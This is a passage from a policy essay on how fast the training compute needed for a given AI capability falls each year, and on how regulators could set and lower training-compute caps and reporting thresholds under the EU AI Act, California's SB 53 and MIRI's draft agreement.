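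Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI essay and led both of the earlier studies, now guesses that compute needs fall by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. He reports an objection to his 2024 paper that he calls "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". The paper assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill argues that this assumption could have biased the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate of efficiency might be as much as nine times slower.

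### Why the estimates differ

Part of the gap comes from what each study measured. The 2024 paper measured text prediction, which improves with pre-training, while the two 2025 studies used tests on which post-training helps a lot. Scher's index also includes tasks in which a model uses software tools, and two years earlier developers hardly trained models for such tasks. Newer models may also have been trained more on questions in the style of the tests, or even on some of the test questions themselves. Either would make them look more efficient than they are.

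The estimate also depends on the score chosen as the target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, on image recognition, explains that harder targets make better methods look more important, because an older method might need an enormous amount of compute to reach them. In Scher's data, the yearly factor ranges from 2 at one score to about 30,000 at another. A critic in the comments took this range as a sign that Scher's method was unreliable. But when asked for a forecast, the critic expected the compute needed to reach one recent model's score to fall about 13-fold in a year, not far from Scher's figure of 20.

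Better data may account for much of what researchers call algorithmic progress, as Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. Developers have replaced raw web pages with filtered and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about. Larger models generate some of that text, and the usual estimates leave out the compute used to train them. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities for about 3% of the teacher's training compute, which looks like a 30-fold gain in efficiency if we leave out the compute used to train the teacher.

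Ho and colleagues (2025) try to exclude distilled models for this reason. Scher includes them because he wants to know how fast others can catch up once someone has reached a capability, and those others will use whatever models already exist. They also know that the capability is achievable, and often roughly how the leader achieved it.

Advancing the frontier, by contrast, has taken more compute. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models released between 2022 and early 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Training compute for the best-scoring model rose nearly 5,000-fold over the period, and compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. Between early 2023 and late 2024, progress shared by the whole field had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in training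 compute, or roughly 3- to 4-fold a year. But among major developers, the least compute needed for a modest fixed score fell 50-fold in about two years, or about 7-fold a year.

Mertens and colleagues also found that models from the same company, after adjusting for release date, can differ 41-fold in how efficiently they turn compute into test scores. If compute needs fall 3-fold each year, that gap equals more than three years of progress. Models trained under the same cap can therefore differ widely in capability, even on the day the cap takes effect.

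The rate a regulator should plan for depends partly on what the cap counts. If the cap leaves out the compute used for teacher models and synthetic data, distillation lets developers train more capable models under the same cap, and the catch-up rate is the right one to use. If the cap includes that compute, a distilled model no longer appears to need so little, and a rate that excludes distillation is more accurate. A stricter count would therefore reduce the capability developers can reach under the cap at first, and slow its growth afterwards.

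### Whether gains depend on scale

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by training old and new designs themselves. Those who do this find that compute needs fall much more slowly, and the likely reason matters for a cap.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined training recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. With 10^19 FLOP per run, six years of better data cut compute needs by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut them by a factor of 3.7. The newest data and recipe together cut them by a factor of only about 15, or 1.57 a year, which is a third of the product of the two separate reductions.

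The experiment leaves out reinforcement learning, synthetic data and improvements in how models divide text into tokens, so its estimate of how fast compute needs fall is probably too low. Patel and Han also suspect that some gains appear only in larger runs.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that possibility in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by comparing transformers with LSTMs, an older design that was standard for language models until about 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one level of error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower level, which took larger runs. So the saving from switching designs grows with scale. Most smaller improvements since 2017 gave a modest saving that was about the same at every scale they tested.

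They then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for the compute of notable models in 2023. At that scale, an early transformer would be 352 times as efficient as an LSTM. A better balance between model size and training data, which also helps more in larger runs, adds a factor of 3.7. With smaller changes included, the total gain since 2012 is 3,360-fold, or 2.1 times a year. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold.

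Capped models would still benefit from past progress. A limit of 10^24 FLOP is well above the scale at which Gundlach and colleagues calculate their largest gains, and even MIRI's reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP is close to that scale. Nearly all of today's methods would already work well under the cap.

A cap that freezes the size of training runs would stop the gains from growing with scale. Suppose a field discovers nothing new but doubles the size of its runs every year. Measured against LSTMs, its transformers will seem to improve every year, because their advantage grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues show how much the choice of comparison matters. When mixture-of-experts models are trained on ever more compute, their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of 2.

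The fall from 10^24 to 10^22 would also be slower if new methods save a larger share of compute in large runs than in small ones. Each method would shrink the run a capability needs, so the next method would save a smaller share. A constant yearly factor would then overestimate how quickly the capability reaches small clusters.

The evidence for all this is thin. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI describes the calculation as "heroically extrapolating" across five orders of magnitude. The cap is even further from the scale of the experiments. Improvements in data may also follow the opposite pattern. Patel and Han suggest that careful filtering helps small models most, because they have little capacity to spare for junk, while large models can learn from almost anything useful. If so, better data benefits models below a cap the most.

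### Whether the trend would continue under a cap

The measured rates come from a period when the largest training runs kept growing, and some of the progress probably depended on that growth. Developers used larger models to teach smaller ones and to generate synthetic data for them. Researchers also used larger runs to learn which ideas were worth pursuing. A method can look unimpressive in small experiments but prove very useful at scale, so Gundlach and colleagues expect compute limits to make such methods harder to find as well as to use. They conclude that regulatory limits could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

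The slowdown may be smaller than this, for several reasons. Developers who aren't allowed a larger training run have a stronger motive to make the permitted one more efficient. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. But no cap restricted experiments at the time, and it is still disputed whether small experiments are enough. AI systems could also take over some of the research. Much of the progress in data came from trying a different filter, training a small model and checking the result, and automated researchers should be able to do that quickly.

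A cap would probably slow the development of new capabilities sooner than it slowed catching up with existing models. Developers trying to match an existing model can copy its example and, if the law leaves it available, train their own model with its help. No such help exists for an ability that no model has yet. Over time developers would run out of existing models to match, and catching up would slow to the pace of new discoveries. Reaching that point could take years if today's most capable models used about a thousand times as much compute as the cap allows.

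Copying large models with little compute also gets harder if their owners restrict access to them, whatever the cap permits. Patel and Han point out that most of the collections they tested are selections from the same web crawl, so a developer can't keep improving them indefinitely through filtering without new text.

### Gains after pre-training

Most estimates of efficiency don't capture every improvement made after pre-training. Some of these improvements, such as fine-tuning, use a little more training compute. Others use none, because they only change how people run the finished model. A user can write a better prompt, connect the model to a search engine or a code interpreter, or let it reason for longer before answering.

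Epoch AI lists estimates for several of these gains. A single technique applied after pre-training usually improves a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 30 would. The early reasoning models, which developers trained to write out long chains of thought before answering, gained about as much as from a tenfold increase in training compute. The tenfold figure comes from tests of science and mathematics, where long reasoning helps most, so the gain on other tasks is probably smaller.

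A model can score much higher when it reasons for longer. In the data that Scher used, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 50 with its reasoning mode on and 41 with it off. Longer reasoning also costs more money, so the smaller Qwen model that Scher examined cost more to run than its predecessor, despite taking a tenth of the training compute, because it used many more tokens per answer. Returns also diminish, since each further gain tends to require a multiple of the tokens.

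Still, a lot of extra thinking can be affordable. Scher cites a study in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. Someone with a dangerous purpose may care more about whether the model can do a task than about how much it costs.

The cost of running models is falling too. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), better algorithms cut the price of a fixed score on a graduate-level science test by a factor of 3.22 a year (90% confidence interval 1.54 to 6.75) among models with public parameters, after allowing for cheaper hardware. The paper also cites an estimate that developers can cut running costs tenfold by spending 10 to 100 times as much on training. If the trade works equally well in reverse, a developer under a cap could make up for 10 to 100 times less training by spending 10 times as much on each answer.

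These gains weaken a limit on training compute because they raise capability without raising the training compute that an inspector checks. A model trained with 9 × 10^23 FLOP is legal under a cap of 10^24. If longer reasoning improves performance as much as a tenfold increase in training compute, the model may perform on some tasks like an older kind of model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP. It remains legal however the law adds up training runs.

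The gains also apply to models that people already have. A developer who finds a better way to prompt a model or connect it to tools can use that method with every copy of an old model the same day. A cap on new training doesn't prevent this, and an inspector who tested the old model a year earlier would have underestimated what it can now do.

### How long until 10^22 FLOP is enough

If compute needs fall by a constant factor r each year, the number of years for a hundredfold fall is:

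t = ln(100) / ln(r)

The table also shows how long compute needs would take to fall a thousandfold, from 10^27 FLOP to 10^24. After roughly that long, a legal run could match today's leading models, if David Sacks's figure for their compute is right.

| Yearly fall in compute | Source of the rate | From 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP | From 10^27 to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57× | Patel and Han | 10.2 years | 15.3 years |
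| 3× | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 16× | Scher, median | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 60× | Scher, weighted average | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

The slowest rate is probably too slow for planning, because it comes from small runs and leaves out most of what developers do after pre-training. The fastest rate depends on subjective weights and a few steep trend lines. Scher's own 80% range runs from 2 to 200 times a year, so a hundredfold fall could take anywhere from ten months to more than six and a half years.

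Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed for one modest capability has already fallen 50-fold, from about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to about 2.5 × 10^21. Under MIRI's limits, a model with that capability would have gone from needing written approval to needing no report in around two years.

Compute needs start falling when developers first reach a capability, which may be well before a cap takes effect. An ability that took 10^24 FLOP at the end of 2023 would need only about 4 × 10^22 now, even if needs fall by just a factor of 3 each year. Longer reasoning adds a one-off reduction. If that reduction is a factor of 10, a 100-fold fall requires only another factor of 10 from better training, which takes 2.1 years at the same rate instead of 4.2. We shouldn't make the same adjustment to Scher's rates, because his scores already include reasoning models at their highest effort.

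MIRI's limit on unregistered chips is more sensitive than its limit on training to how fast compute needs fall. At the rate the draft agreement assumes, the largest safe cluster would shrink to less than one H100 within three years. At Scher's later estimate of 20 times a year, that would happen within one year. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites a range of 3 to 60 times a year and warns that controlling AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

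## How a cap can be adjusted

A cap is meant to keep models below some level of capability, so it has to fall as developers learn to reach that level with less compute. Lawmakers are under pressure to raise the compute thresholds in most laws that use them. A reporting threshold usually serves to pick out the few leading models, so lawmakers raise it as those models grow and ordinary models pass it.

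### Why reporting thresholds rise

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, projects how many models will pass various compute thresholds. The forecasters assumed that the compute available for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year. They assigned 30% to 40% of it to training released models, then divided that share between large and small models in roughly the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. The table gives the median number of models above each threshold at the end of the year, with the 90% range in brackets.

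| Threshold | 2024 | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 23 (18–27) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 0 | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

By these medians, about 25 models exceed 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, 10^26 at the end of 2026 and 10^27 at the end of 2028. A regulator who wanted to keep supervising about 25 models would have to raise the threshold tenfold every two years. If compute needs fell threefold a year, a cap that also started at 10^25 FLOP would have to drop to about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP over the same four years. The threshold would end up about 8,000 times as high as the cap.

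When the forecasters applied their method to 2020 through 2023, the real counts all fell within the 90% ranges. But their data cover only notable models, so the medians are probably too low.

A reporting threshold meant to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability would have to fall, just like a cap. The EU's AI Act instead targets "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission doesn't consider this a fixed level.

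### Thresholds tied to the largest model

A law can avoid repeated amendments by defining its threshold relative to the training compute of the largest model. In one version, a regulator identifies that model at the start of each quarter. For the next three months, reporting duties apply to any new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects that such a rule would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, though the 90% ranges run from about 6 to 35. The median stays roughly steady because the threshold rises with the largest model's compute.

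Setting a cap as a fraction of the largest model's training compute would not work. Suppose the largest model took 10^27 FLOP and a law bans training with more than a tenth of that record, which sets the cap at 10^26 FLOP. If everyone obeys, nobody trains a larger model and the cap stays at 10^26, however much methods improve. If somebody breaks the law and trains a model with 10^28 FLOP, the cap rises to 10^27 for everyone else.

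### A formula for a falling cap

To hold capability constant, a cap has to fall as fast as compute needs do:

cap(t) = cap(0) / g^t

Here cap(0) is the starting limit, t is the number of years since then, and g is the efficiency gain, the factor by which compute needs fall each year. With g = 3, a cap of 10^24 FLOP drops to 3.3 × 10^23 after one year and 1.1 × 10^23 after two. A law could apply the formula monthly, lowering the limit by about 8.7% each time instead of by two-thirds once a year.

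Published estimates of g range from about 1.6 to 60, so any schedule could be badly wrong. The table shows what happens if the law's schedule is based on a g of 3 but the true value is 6.

| Years | Cap in the law | Cap needed to hold capability constant | Cap is too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2× |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 4× |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^21 | 8× |
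| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 1.3 × 10^20 | 32× |

The error is the ratio of the two rates, raised to the power t, so it doubles every year in this example. After three years, a legal run of 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP can achieve what took 8 × 10^24 FLOP at the start. Even so, the schedule is much better than a fixed cap, which would be 216 times too high by then.

If the law assumed a g of 6 and the true figure was 3, the cap would be eight times too low after three years. Developers would have lost some useful models, but the regulator could raise the cap and let them start again. The regulator couldn't undo the training of a dangerous model whose parameters people had already copied. Anyone who accepts the case for a cap should therefore assume a fairly high g, though those who doubt that case will worry more about losing useful models.

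The formula also assumes that every kind of AI improves at the same rate. Estimates of g come mostly from language models, and progress in weather models may be much slower. If so, a falling cap would cut a weather scientist's compute by two-thirds each year while better methods made up for little of the loss, and exemptions for specialised models would matter more as the cap fell.

### Who can change the number

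The European Commission can raise or lower the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP through a delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers the Act gives it. The Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as developments to consider so that the threshold will "reflect the state of the art". The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, can normally block a delegated act by objecting, but neither has to vote for it.

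This procedure should be quick, but it doesn't appear to have changed the threshold yet. In July 2025 the Commission was planning to brief member states on an update, according to Bertuzzi (2025), a reporter at the regulatory news service MLex. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies, and experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. But in April 2026 Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months.

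Amendments to the AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026 mainly give companies more time to prepare for the rules on high-risk AI systems. They don't suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The threshold still seems to be 10^25 in early December, about 17 months after the plan to update it became public. If a cap stayed unchanged for that long while compute needs fell threefold a year, it would loosen nearly fivefold. A regulator might move faster if it thought lives were at stake, but companies would lobby harder against a lower cap than they do for a higher reporting threshold.

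The European Commission can soften its threshold without amending it. A developer whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, and the Commission considers how far it exceeds the threshold, along with test scores and other evidence. As the leading models advance, developers of models just above the threshold should find it easier to avoid the extra duties. The duties apply while the Commission decides, and a promise of good safeguards isn't grounds for an exception.

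In California, officials can recommend changing SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations, but changing it would take a new law. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the Department of Technology to report by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, on whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider federal and international definitions and aim for rules that are simple and that let developers know before training whether the law covers them. These would be good criteria for a cap as well.

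But the department's task is to keep the law focused on models "at the frontier", which suggests a higher threshold. The law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the review as a response to "scope creep", since more developers will pass a fixed threshold as computing technology improves and investment grows. The department took public comments until 1 June 2026, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The State of California's official listing, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no finished report as of August. An earlier California bill, which never became law, would have had a state agency update the definition by regulation every year, according to the California Legislature. That would have been faster because legislators wouldn't have had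 to vote on each change.

MIRI's draft agreement has the fastest procedure. If waiting would create a security risk, the director-general of its technical body can immediately change the training limits, the permitted size of unregistered chip clusters and the boundaries of restricted research. A change lapses after thirty days unless the executive council approves it, and the United States and China each have a veto. The council can end the director-general's four-year term early, which may discourage unpopular decisions.

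The thirty-day limit matters less for runs above 10^22 FLOP, because inspectors from both countries must approve each one. If China let an emergency reduction lapse, American inspectors could still refuse every run above the reduced cap. Neither country could refuse runs below 10^22 FLOP, which need no approval. The power to let a reduction lapse is therefore most harmful when new methods make runs this small dangerous.

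The 2023 proposal to limit a model's whole compute graph would raise its thresholds slightly every day on a published schedule, because a sudden increase at the end of a pause could bring a sudden jump in capability. When a discovery made training more efficient, a neutral international board of experts would lower the thresholds by a formal but very rapid vote. The proposal gives no rates. If the limit rose by 0.1% a day, it would grow by 44% in a year. If the board also failed to adjust for a threefold efficiency gain, the effective compute of the largest legal run would grow more than fourfold.

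| Procedure | Who decides | Evidence | Speed | Who can block a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Technological progress and the state of the art | No fixed timetable | Parliament or Council |
| California's SB 53 | State legislature | Yearly report with expert and public input | Ordinary legislation | Legislature or governor |
| MIRI's draft, emergency change | Director-general, then the council | A security risk from waiting | Immediate, but lapses after 30 days | United States or China |
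| 2023 compute-graph proposal, reduction | International board of experts | Discoveries that make training more efficient | Very rapid | The board, by voting against it |

In all four, the number stays the same or rises if the people in charge can't agree to lower it. That default suits a reporting threshold. Under a cap, however, every disagreement loosens the rule, as it would at the yearly conference in Miotti's treaty. A better default would be for the cap to fall on schedule unless the parties agreed to stop it. Governments might be reluctant to join on those terms, since none could later stop the tightening alone.

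### Late measurements and sudden discoveries

A regulator can only measure g after developers have used the new methods. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* excludes 2024 data from its model because the database lags several months behind releases, and a regulator using such a database would have the same problem. If a cap reflects the methods of L years ago, it is too high by a factor of g^L. If g is 6, collecting data takes six months and changing the rule takes another three, the cap would be about 3.8 times too high.

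A cap could also make efficiency gains harder to track. Developers publish these gains partly to win customers and attract researchers, but they would have a reason to withhold them if publication led to a lower limit. MIRI's agreement gives the technical body another source of evidence. Scher and colleagues want the body to monitor training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and evaluate the resulting models, partly so that it can adjust the limits.

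Sudden discoveries are even harder to adjust for. If a new design cut compute needs by a factor of 7.2, as the transformer may have done, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to drop immediately to about 1.4 × 10^23. The largest safe unregistered cluster would shrink from 16 H100s to two. The director-general could announce both changes within a day, but governments would need much longer to find every group of three or more chips.

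### Models trained under the old limit

Some models that were legal when developers trained them will exceed a lowered cap. Miotti's treaty would outlaw them, because its ban covers possession and use. Scher and colleagues point out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the United States and other powers scrap dozens of large warships. Deleting models would be harder to verify than scrapping ships, because a government can't know that every copy is gone.

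Whether old models should be withdrawn when a cap falls depends on why it fell. Suppose a developer trained a model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, and a year later the cap drops to 3.3 × 10^23 because methods have improved threefold. The new cap permits models slightly more capable than the old one, so banning the old one would achieve nothing. But if the regulator lowered the cap because tests had shown that models near 10^24 FLOP were dangerous, the old model is one it should worry about. A law could let people keep old models after a routine reduction and require a separate decision to withdraw them after a finding of danger.

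Existing laws mostly give old models time to comply or exempt them. Developers whose general-purpose models were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the AI Act, according to Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation*. Two years is reasonable for writing documentation but would be far too long for a model that people could use to cause a catastrophe. MIRI's agreement allows old models to stay in use but limits their further training to 10^23 FLOP. That limit would have to fall with the cap, because better post-training methods can improve old models.

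Further training also complicates a cumulative count. If a model took 6 × 10^23 FLOP in the first year and the cap then drops to 3.3 × 10^23, simple addition would prevent any more training. A regulator could instead weight each year's compute by how efficient methods were at the time:

C(0) + g × C(1) + g² × C(2) + … ≤ cap(0)

C(0) is the compute used in the starting year, C(1) the compute used a year later, and so on. With g = 3 and a starting cap of 10^24 FLOP, the developer could use another 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP in the second year, since 6 × 10^23 + 3 × (1.3 × 10^23) is just under 10^24. The weights are only as accurate as the estimate of g, but they apply the same standard to old and new models.

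Developers would also need to know which limit applied to a run already under way when the cap changed. For routine reductions, the fairest choice is the limit in force on the day the run was approved, because a developer can't redesign a half-finished run. In an emergency, the regulator would need the power to stop the run.

### When ordinary computers can break the cap

If a cap keeps falling, people will eventually be able to exceed it on computers nobody monitors. The table shows how much compute various hardware can do in a year, at 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation, and how soon a cap that starts at 10^24 FLOP would fall to that amount. The last row assumes a home computer a tenth as fast as an H100.

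| Hardware | FLOP in a year | Years until the cap falls to this level, g = 3 | Years, g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 5 × 10^23 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 1 H100 | 3.1 × 10^22 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Home computer | 3.1 × 10^21 | 5.3 | 3.2 |

The first row shows that lowering the cap would achieve little unless the limit on unregistered chips were lowered too. Within eight months, the owner of 16 H100s could break the cap with a year-long run outside any monitored facility. In the last row, enforcing the cap would mean monitoring home computers, which Scher and colleagues oppose. The lowest practical cap is therefore around 10^22 FLOP, or perhaps a little lower if few people would run a computer for a year to train one illegal model.

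A regulator could lower the legal cap, and large companies would probably comply because inspectors visit their facilities. This might slow the most capable developers, but it wouldn't stop a determined individual. A government that wanted to hold capability constant for longer would therefore have to slow the fall in compute needs, for instance by restricting research.

### A margin at the start or tests below the cap

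A regulator could set the initial cap well below the level it considers dangerous instead of lowering the cap every year. If reaching that level takes m times as much compute as the cap allows, and compute needs fall by a factor of g each year, the margin lasts ln(m) / ln(g) years. A tenfold margin lasts 2.1 years with g = 3 and 1.3 years with g = 6. A hundredfold margin lasts twice as long.

A margin needs no yearly measurement or vote, and it covers some sudden discoveries that a schedule would miss. MIRI chose 10^24 FLOP partly to leave such a buffer. However, nobody knows m. DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to Scher and colleagues. A cap of 10^24 FLOP is therefore only about one year of threefold progress below an existing model that MIRI considers safe. The real margin is larger by an unknown amount.

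The regulator could replace the guess about g with a measurement by testing models trained just below the cap. On the day the cap took effect, it would record how well the best legal models did on a fixed set of tests. Every six months it would have developers train models of several sizes with their latest methods, to find the smallest run that reached the recorded scores. If that run took 2 × 10^23 FLOP, that would become the new cap. This method would measure gains from better data and distillation as well as from better algorithms, and the regulator could also let models use tools and reason at length in the tests.

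Adjusting the cap based on capability tests has the usual weaknesses of such tests. Developers may train for the tests, which would make the cap fall too fast, or hold back their best methods, which would keep the cap too high. The regulator could keep some tests secret and inspect the training code, but it couldn't find a method that a developer never used under supervision.

Tests also detect a gain only after someone has trained a model that benefits from it. With g = 6, capability at the cap can grow by the equivalent of 2.4 times more compute between two rounds of tests. A 2.4-fold margin would cover ordinary progress, but the margin would have to be about 18-fold to also cover another discovery as large as the transformer. A cap adjusted through tests therefore also needs a margin, though a smaller one than a cap that nobody ever revises.

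The most workable arrangement is probably to start with a generous margin, lower the cap by default on a published schedule, and correct the rate through regular tests. The director-general's emergency power would still be useful for sudden discoveries, provided a reduction stayed in force until the council agreed to reverse it.
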